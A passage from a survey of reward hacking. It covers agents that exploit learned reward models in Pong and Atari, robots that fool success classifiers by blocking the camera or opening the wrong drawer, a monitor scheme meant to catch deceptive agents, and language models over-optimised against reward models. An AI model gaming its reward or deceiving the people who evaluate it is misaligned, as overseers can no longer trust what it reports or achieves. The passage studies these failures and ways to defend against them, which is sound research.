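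Li and colleagues propose having a second model examine what the evaluator missed. The agent earns its usual reward for how the outcome looks. A monitor, also a language model, reads the full record of the agent's actions and tries to point out deception, and a fixed verifier checks the monitor's claim against the record. If the claim holds up, the monitor earns a reward and the agent receives a penalty. In the invented example, the agent would do better by trying to grasp than by hovering if each hover drew a penalty of more than 0.64. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, the agent does best by not deceiving. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier, as long as its errors don't change which of the monitor's possible reports scores highest and the penalties still outweigh the gains from deception.

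They trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on role-playing, question answering with search, and a simulated web shop. On the role-playing task, the method reduced deception by 26.0 percent more than the best alternative. On the other two tasks, it improved success without deception by 15.3 and 39.8 percent, and the gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. These are better tests than a handful of toy environments because both the agents and the monitor had to handle open-ended text. But the approach relies on the record containing the evidence. For a simulated hand, that record could include the exact distance between the fingers and the ball. If the only record were the video from the original camera, the monitor would have to judge the grasp from the same view that misled the evaluators.

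## Pong, Atari and reward models that guessed wrong in new situations

The grasping hand exploit worked because people misjudged what they saw. A learned reward can also fail when every human judgement is correct, because the reward model may overrate behaviour that nobody compared. An early example of this extrapolation error came from the video game Pong.

### Pong without new comparisons

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the other misses. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

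Leike and colleagues blamed the rallies on human feedback ending early, but in the paper's test a program judged the clips. It preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the game, so no evaluator could have mistaken a rally for a win. The program supplied roughly 5,000 comparisons, about as many as people gave in the main Atari experiments.

The problem was the choice of clips for comparison. At the start of training the agent moves at random, and a random Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips would have shown many lost points and hardly any won ones. Christiano and colleagues write that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. A model fitted to such clips could easily learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good.

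A hypothetical example shows why rallying then becomes the best policy. Suppose an agent that plays to win takes three out of five points. If the reward is 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, attacking earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per point, and an endless rally earns 0. If the reward model has learned the penalty for losing but gives 0 for a win, attacking earns an average of −0.4 and the rally still earns 0.

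Leike and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, in which the reward model overpredicts the reward for situations without feedback. That would also produce endless rallies, since a small excess in predicted reward each second adds up. The two explanations are compatible, and neither publication reports a measurement that would distinguish them.

### Why the errors attract the policy

The reward model's output is $\hat r = r + e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ is the model's error. Training on human comparisons keeps $e$ small for behaviour like that in the clips, but does little to limit it elsewhere. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase $\hat r$, which it can do by increasing either $r$ or $e$. So even if the model underestimates the reward for unfamiliar behaviour as often as it overestimates it, the policy will tend to find the behaviour that is overestimated.

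The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in standard terms. It distinguishes the distribution $P_0$ that supplied the comparisons from the distribution $P_{\hat\pi}$ that the optimised policy produces. Predicting preferences well under $P_0$ does not guarantee good behaviour under $P_{\hat\pi}$. Held-out comparisons also come from $P_0$, so a reward model can pass a test on them and still fail as a training target.

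More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited practice. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and fitting it to old behaviour puts the errors where that behaviour was rare. Collecting feedback throughout training is meant to make the model accurate on the current policy's behaviour instead.

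### Nine games and a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more thoroughly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which were added to the usual set, are hard to explore, and an agent acting at random may go a long time without scoring. So the researchers first had each agent imitate a few recorded games by an expert player, before training continued with comparisons.

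The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments the evaluator was again a program that chose the clip with the higher game reward. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't use it.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the method already beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and it surpassed human performance in Pong and Enduro. But it usually scored lower than agents trained directly on the game score. In Hero, one version averaged about 35,000 points, against 106,000 for an agent trained on the score. In Private Eye, the agent with the learned reward did better, with 52,000 points against 42,500.

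Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had the benefit of all 6,800 comparisons from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, and the researchers found that the score dropped when the agent learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model.

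The published curves of this collapse show only one training run per game. They are good evidence that the collapse happens, but they can't show how often it would happen with other starting points or other frozen reward models.

The paper also doesn't say outright whether people or the program supplied the comparisons behind the frozen models. It was almost certainly the program, because the researchers chose the model from the "best seed" (the best of several runs with different random starting points) and had only one run per game with human evaluators. Some versions of the method also added 1,000 automatic comparisons that always ranked the expert's clip above the untrained agent's, and these could contain mistakes. But they covered only behaviour from before the main training, so they can't have favoured an exploit that a later agent discovered.

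### Rewards at the wrong moment

Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With the program's comparisons, the two generally agreed well, especially over the longer stretches, but the match was coarser over the short ones. They concluded that an agent can exploit the reward model in games where imprecise timing of rewards makes this possible.

Suppose, for example, that a game gives points for picking up a key. Each comparison is between whole clips, and the reward model learns only from each clip's total reward. Nearly every clip that includes the pickup also includes the moment just before it, so the model can fit the data almost as well by rewarding the agent for standing next to the key. Of the 26 possible 25-step clips that include at least one of two neighbouring moments, 24 include both, so only the other two could show which moment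 deserves the reward.

The mistake is harmless as long as the agent then takes the key, because the total reward over a minute of play is still right. But the key disappears only when the agent takes it, so an agent can stand next to it indefinitely. A new agent that discovers this collects the reward at every step and never scores. This example illustrates how a reward model can closely match the score on one agent's behaviour and be badly wrong on another's; it does not describe what the agents in the three games did.

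In games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no points, so the program labels them ties and the reward model learns little about where points come from. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when compared with one worth 11 as with one worth 100. To learn the difference, the model needs other comparisons with clips whose values lie in between.

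### When people did the judging

The runs with human evaluators, who were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, went wrong for different reasons. Their feedback gave better results than the program's in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down deaths, which the game score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Random mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of the human labels had little effect in most games but seriously worsened the problem in this one. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the resulting reward sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit.

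All of this could happen without the reward model extrapolating badly, because it may have learned exactly what the contractors rewarded, which was a different goal from the game's. The contractors were not necessarily careless either. It is reasonable to think that dying is bad in a game about exploring a temple, and the low score partly reflects the choice of score as the measure. The instructions may also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues' sheet for Breakout put hitting the ball with the paddle first in its list of good play, and Ibarz and colleagues say they gave their contractors the same instructions, at least about judging only what the clip shows.

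The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to help it. Their labels instead created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour rather than moving on. A hand-written reward for intermediate steps caused a similar problem for the boat in CoastRunners, but here the problem came from human judgements.

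### The case for continuing feedback

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model, and they take this as evidence that online feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's behaviour, it appears in the clips shown to the evaluator. The evaluator sees that the agent isn't scoring and prefers other clips. The reward model then lowers its prediction, and the agent no longer benefits from the exploit.

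This is the best evidence for the defence. With the same method, kind of reward model and games, the researchers saw lasting exploitation when the reward model got no new feedback, and noticed none when it did. This also fits the Pong result from the year before.

However, the comparison changed the agent as well as freezing the reward model. The new agent had to start from scratch with a reward fitted to its predecessor's behaviour. A cleaner test of online feedback would have frozen the model and kept training the original agent, or given the new agent fresh comparisons. Without those runs, it isn't clear how much of the damage came from stopping the feedback.

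Continuing feedback also did not prevent exploits. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many errors. In a game, a temporary exploit only wastes training time, but a robot near people or a program with access to a bank account could do serious harm the first time it exploits its reward.

How long an exploit lasts depends on how soon somebody sees it. The program labelled clips after every 100,000 steps, but people labelled them only about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, which is about 22 hours of play. The researchers also reduced the rate of feedback as training went on, because an accurate model is most valuable early. They collected about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps near the start and about 5 near the end. At the later rate, the evaluator sees ten clips per 100,000 steps, so an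 exploit that takes up 1 percent of the agent's time would appear in about one clip per million steps and could go uncorrected for a long time.

The reward for dropping the ball in Pong and Breakout is also a problem for the optimistic conclusion, because it arose while people were still giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues treat it as a mismatch between two goals, not as reward hacking. But the contractors presumably didn't want the agent to drop the ball, so dropping it would count as specification gaming under the broader definition. New comparisons could not remove the incentive as long as the contractors kept preferring the easy hits that followed.

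### New agents on old rewards

If a reward model is accurate only for the agent trained alongside it, it is doubtful whether the method has learned the task's reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about this problem, which Ibarz and colleagues had covered in half a page. The paper uses the term "relearning failure" for cases where a new agent trained on the frozen reward does badly by the true reward.

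Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forwards. A program supplied 2,000 comparisons, with some random variation in its answers. The researchers varied how much the original agent practised while they collected these comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model. With more practice, the original agents ran better but the new agents did worse.

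The researchers hypothesize that the amount of practice changes what the comparisons cover. When the original agent had 8 million steps of practice, most clips showed it running well. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good. A reward model fitted to the 8-million-step clips can distinguish good running from slightly better running, but has little information about how a robot flailing on the ground should begin. In a small grid world, however, more practice did not have the same effect. A new agent that fails because it gets no useful guidance hasn't exploited anything, so not every relearning failure is reward gaming.

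A second experiment shows something closer to an exploit. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and the reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards in it, which the researchers call "reward delusions". With a single reward model, some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because the five rarely made the same large mistake in the same place.

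Averaging reward models isn't a general solution. Christiano and colleagues normally averaged three, so if they changed only the timing of the comparisons in their Pong test, the rallies occurred despite the averaging. McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks, and they say it is unclear whether the failures in Atari have the same cause.

Later results were more mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) froze learned rewards for two simulated walking robots and trained new agents on them. On the two-legged walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the agents trained alongside the reward. On the four-legged robot, ordinary reward models gave worse, equal or better results depending on the amount of feedback. Reward models that had also learned to predict how the robot's movements change its state did better. With more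 than 200 comparisons, new agents trained on them outperformed the agents trained alongside the reward and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. The risk of freezing a reward model therefore depends on the task and the model, and a collapse like the one in Hero is not inevitable.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the original agent is better described as a way of learning policies, with the reward as a helpful intermediate step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* similarly suggests, on theoretical grounds, that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy and not as specifications to optimise. This limitation is acceptable to someone who needs only one good Pong player and can discard the reward model, but it is more serious for anyone who hoped to learn a statement of what people want and use it to train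 a stronger agent.

### When judging is slow or difficult

Atari suits online feedback because a clip takes a few seconds to judge and an agent that isn't scoring is usually easy to recognise. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person can give 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours. If each comparison took an hour, as it might for a long technical report, the same schedule would take more than three working years.

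*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported some of the first such experiments with language models. It compared feedback collected throughout training (online) with feedback collected only on the original model's outputs (offline). The choice made no real difference when the models continued stories in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries, evaluators preferred the online model on 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles, and the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate. This supports the lesson from Atari, although the researchers warn that results varied a great deal between training runs and that they could do only a few.

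Online collection also made it harder to check the evaluators. By the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of the bad labels. The researchers also failed to notice that evaluators were probably using copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. The summarising model ended up copying whole sentences most of the time, and evaluators preferred its summaries even to those written by people. Frequent feedback corrects a reward model's wrong guesses about new behaviour, but it also passes on evaluators' bad habits more quickly.

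As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, freezing the reward model while the policy trains, then collecting another batch from the new policy. OpenAI's next project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), alternated between collecting large batches and retraining. With more time to instruct and monitor the evaluators, the researchers got them to agree with the researchers' own judgements 77 percent of the time. The drawback is that each policy trains against a frozen model until the next batch arrives.

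Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well such rounds work, using a larger reward model in place of human evaluators. Exploitation shrank over four rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three and a little exploitation remained at the end. The best procedure kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model every round. Policies that carried on from the previous round often could not recover from earlier exploitation, even with a newly trained reward model. Correcting the reward was usually enough to correct the agent in Atari but often not enough for these small language models, so it mattered how far the exploitation had gone before the correction.

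Recent methods try to update the reward model more often without asking people each time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques. Because the critiques change during training, each iteration starts by recalibrating a second model that scores them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and improves the reward model by having it sort the current policy's responses into positive and negative examples. This keeps the examples up to date with little extra work. But the program that judged Atari clips could look up the game score, while a reward model sorting its own examples has no such score to check against. If it overrates a new kind of response, it may well sort that response into the positive examples.

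## Robots trained on learned success detectors

The Atari reward models learned from comparisons between clips. Robotics researchers often use a simpler judgement, whether an image shows the completed task. To train a robot to push a mug onto a coaster, for example, they collect photographs of mugs on coasters and mugs elsewhere, and train an image classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then gives each new camera image a probability of success, and the reward is based on that probability.

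Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain the appeal. Without such a classifier, a robot often needs special equipment for each task, such as a thermal camera to follow a liquid or an accelerometer on a door. Their reward for an image $s$ is

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

A success probability of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, 0.5 gives −0.7, and 0.99 gives −0.01. The probability often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the robot some guidance before it first succeeds.

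### How a policy finds the classifier's mistakes

The problem usually starts with gaps in the negative examples, because a task can be unfinished in endless ways and people photograph only some of them. At first the robot moves at random, and nearly all its images score close to zero. Eventually the arm reaches a position that none of the negative examples include, and the classifier happens to assign it a higher probability of success. As in Atari, training then shifts the policy towards the overestimate. Small variations on that position score even higher, and the policy settles on the best of these.

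*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier's success probability reached 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The policy had found a peculiar arm movement that was missing from the negative examples.

A policy can exploit a success classifier even if the classifier does well on ordinary tests. If the classifier accepts one in a hundred images of failure, the shortest physical experiment by Singh and colleagues, at about 6,200 time steps, was long enough for roughly 60 false positives. The policy needs only one that it can reproduce.

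The simulated hand that hovered in front of a ball misled the people judging it, so asking them again only confirmed the mistake. A success classifier can be exploited even when every human label is correct. Anyone could see that the green object had missed the marker, and adding that label to the training data would teach the classifier to reject similar images. These exploits are therefore easier to repair, provided someone finds and labels the images that fool the classifier.

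### Choosing which pictures to label

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) proposed a fix that doesn't require a person to look for exploits. It treats every image the policy produces as a failure, retrains the classifier, trains the policy again and repeats. An exploit therefore becomes a negative example once the policy starts using it. In a simulated pushing task, the final distance to the goal was 0.25 with a fixed classifier and 0.09 with this method. The drawback was that it used 10,000 example images of success.

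Singh and colleagues used only 80 examples, but they also had a person answer questions during training. At fixed intervals, their software picks the image with the highest success probability since the last question and asks the person whether the task is done. This worked better than the more usual choice of asking about the image the classifier is least sure about. The aim is to catch the false positives that the policy is exploiting, which have high scores.

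They tested the method on a physical Sawyer arm, with 25 to 75 questions per run and one to four hours of practice. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task on the physical robot | Fixed classifier | Policy's images as failures | Questions only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
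| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, but the figures count completed tasks, not exploits. In the simulated door-opening task, even a robot rewarded for true success failed in nearly every run, presumably because it succeeded too rarely to learn from the reward. Some of the fixed classifier's zero success rates could have a similar cause.

In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (2018), Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues trained a physical robot to insert pegs and clips. A fixed detector gave a reward when it estimated the probability of success at more than 88 percent, and agents occasionally exploited its false positives. The researchers suspected that this happened because the policy received the detector's internal features as input. They trained a second detector, kept its features from the policy, and gave a reward only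 when both detectors' estimates passed 88 percent. They say this prevented the exploits, but give no counts.

### Out of the camera's view

Access to the detector's features can't be the whole explanation. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) gave their policies only numerical descriptions of a simulated scene, while the reward model received images. The policies still found exploits that depended on the camera.

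In one task, a simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object. The agent dropped it while the gripper was outside the camera's view, but the predicted reward stayed high. In another, the arm had to stack a red cube on a blue one, and the agent earned a high reward by blocking the camera's view of all the objects. The training labels came from the simulator's true reward, so human labeling errors did not cause either failure. The reward model had to give a score even when the cubes were hidden, whereas a person could have answered "can't tell".

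Xu and Denil tried to prevent this by using the lowest prediction from several reward models. On a simulated walking task, the policy improved at first and then deteriorated, because none of the models was reliable on the new images.

Their repair adds a second network that predicts whether an image is close enough to the labelled ones for the reward model to be reliable. If not, the reward is zero. The labelled images serve as reliable examples, but the robot's own images include both reliable and unreliable ones. Treating them all as unreliable, much as the 2018 method treated them all as failures, causes a new problem as the robot improves. Its good images come to resemble the labelled ones, so the network starts to separate the two by irrelevant details and blocks rewards the robot should receive.

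Positive-unlabeled learning avoids this by assuming that some fraction $\eta$ of the robot's images is trustworthy, without saying which. Let $p$ be the share of labelled images that the network accepts and $u$ the share of the robot's images that it accepts. If the trustworthy images resemble the labelled ones, the share of untrustworthy images that it accepts is

$$f = \frac{u - \eta p}{1 - \eta}$$

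For example, if the network accepts every labelled image and 60 percent of the robot's images, and $\eta$ is 0.5, then $f$ is 0.2. Training can push $f$ down even though nobody has marked any images as untrustworthy. But Xu and Denil had to find $\eta$ by trial and error, and they kept it fixed although the true fraction changes as the robot learns.

With this repair, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The stacking policy kept improving past the point where a version that treated the robot's images as negative examples began to get worse. The results are learning curves and a few illustrated exploits, so they don't show how often the agents hid from the camera before and after the repair.

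*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) dealt with similar exploits on a physical Sawyer arm. People watched videos of the robot and drew curve sketches showing its progress at each moment. A reward model trained on these sketches then scored a large store of old robot recordings, and the policy learned from those without moving the robot. Early policies often exploited reward delusions like those in the two-room grid world. When people saw this, they drew progress curves for those episodes, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy.

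Two or three rounds were typically enough. In the stacking task, the first agent picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The final agents lifted ordinary blocks in 80 percent of trials, stacked them in 60 percent, and lifted a cloth in 74 percent. In a separate experiment, people added about 65 sketches while a robot was learning to insert a USB key, and its success rate passed 80 percent within eight hours. Cabi and colleagues do not give comparable rates for the first round. Each round also added new robot data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing delusions.

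### Vision-language models as judges

All these reward models had to be trained separately for each task. A vision-language model, which learns from large collections of images and text, can judge a new task from a written instruction. Its training data is far broader than that of a classifier trained on 80 photographs, so one might expect fewer false positives.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of physical robots, asking each model to score progress from 1 to 5. No model did well across all the tasks. Existing robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers made examples of failure by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. They used these to train their own judge, RoboReward-8B. Training a physical robot with its rewards worked better than using rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but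 not as well as using rewards given by people.

In other work, learned success detectors still counted failures as successes. *VLAW* (2026) found a model's yes-or-no verdicts too optimistic, and got substantially fewer false positives by accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This works as long as the model is less confident about its false positives than about real successes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy learning to assemble a nut collected increasing predicted reward from false positives but never completed the task.

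The error rate depends heavily on the judge. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 judges on 1,117 videos of physical robots, with special attention to failures that look like successes, such as wiping with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. A judge gave false credit if it scored such a failure at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and a specialised model called Robometer gave false credit to few of these failures, while three other specialised models gave it to half or more.

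### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a policy trained against Robometer can still exploit it. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The researchers rewarded some policies with Robometer's score and others with the simulator's record of task completion. They then ran some of the trained policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, using 120 trials for each row of results.

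| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical robot: right drawer | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

"Wrong drawer" counts only attempts that failed to open the correct drawer. Unlike the collapses in Atari, this exploit appeared while the success rate was rising, so tracking that rate alone would not have revealed it. RoboReward-8B produced the same pattern in simulation.

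Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most failures barely move a drawer, so they are easy to score low. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54 percent, close to chance. Robometer's published training recipe also stops an attempt when the success probability passes 0.6. In one set of simulated runs, this threshold accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 percent of successes.

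Luo and colleagues explain the growth of both outcomes with a standard result. If training maximises reward but pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal new probability of an attempt $\tau$ is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. A rough calculation that gives every attempt its group's average score and sets $\beta$ to 0.5 predicts that successes rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, which is close to what happened. Wrong-drawer failures did not have to score higher than successes to become more common, because both outcomes replaced attempts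 that had achieved almost nothing.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a second simulated task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts, and in the other two they disappeared.

This complicates a finding by Lee and colleagues that, in simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. Better accuracy may help on average but still leave a single error that policies can exploit. Luo and colleagues suggest labelling a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and checking whether failures with the wrong object score higher than the attempts they could replace. Their repair, in the last row of the table, returns every object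 not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. The repair needs a simulator during training, but its benefit carried over to the physical robot.

### More cameras, joint data and touch

The wrong drawer was in plain view and Robometer had eight frames of video, so neither video nor a second camera addresses that error. Extra views help when the first camera misses what determines whether the task succeeded. Liang and colleagues compared views of the same physical attempts and found that nearly every judge was worse at telling progress from setbacks when the view was poor. None could signal that the evidence was insufficient. When the view showed nothing of the task, most judges that compared pairs of images still indicated progress, which suggests that a robot could still earn reward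 by blocking the camera.

Five models with a separate input for each camera improved when they received all the views. A poor main view plus two others gave better results than a good view alone. Another model, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol received the video frames in order, it detected only 24 percent of the moments at which a robot lost progress. These tests used recorded videos, so they measure the models' accuracy but not their resistance to a policy trained against them.

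Joint positions can reveal some false successes. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied simulated episodes that a robot had wrongly logged as successful. Joint data alone revealed almost all of these failures when the task was to pass a cube from one arm to the other, but only some when it was to insert a peg. Adding vision to the peg task revealed most of the rest.

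Touch can also be ambiguous. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets strong resistance both when it goes fully into the socket and when it jams against the surrounding panel. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of force and movement to confirm a failure. The detector is used to start a recovery, not to reward a policy, so it has not faced a robot that is rewarded for finding jams that feel like a fit.

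## What happens when a language model is optimised hard against a reward model

Most of the exploits in games and robotics are single cases in which an agent found a loophole. Nobody knows how much optimisation it took, or whether a little less would have been harmless. Language models made these questions practical to study because they write thousands of answers quickly. Researchers can optimise a little or a lot against a reward model and check at each stage whether the answers have really improved.

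Learning from comparisons carried over to text with few changes. People compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The policy is a language model, and the reward model is usually a language model with an added output. It gives each answer a single score instead of adding up scores for each moment of a clip.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The OpenAI project behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* subtracted a penalty from each answer's score:

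$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The penalty is large for an answer that training has made much more probable. Its average over the answers that the trained model writes, leaving out the weight $\beta$, is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

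$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. If training removes half a model's usual answers and makes each of the others twice as probable, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At a divergence of 10, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as probable as before.

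The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. The agents that exploited frozen reward models in Atari were trained without such a penalty.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

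The researchers then trained policies against an early version of the reward model, using penalties of different strengths to vary how hard each policy was optimised. Labellers compared the results with the human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

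The paper includes summaries from a policy at a divergence of about 250. The summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a complaint about a compromise and a misspelt plea for help. Posts about gymnastics, a flatmate's rent and old scars were summarised in almost the same way. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist, which may be part of why the reward model scored them well.

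This is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It also happened with ROUGE, a hand-written measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. The learned reward was exploitable, but it was still a clear improvement on ROUGE.

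### A large reward model in place of people

Asking people to judge every stage of every run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these reward models, and scored its answers with the gold model to see whether they had improved.

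The experiments optimised the language model either by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Best-of-$n$ sampling changes no parameters, but it changes the distribution of answers, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting model.

That divergence follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible answers by the reward model's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ falls at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

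$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the starting model is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Best-of-$n$ therefore has to generate a very large number of answers to move far from the starting model.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

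$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The scores are in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, and the starting model averages 0. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

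### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$a - 2bd = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the height of the peak, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0, \qquad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

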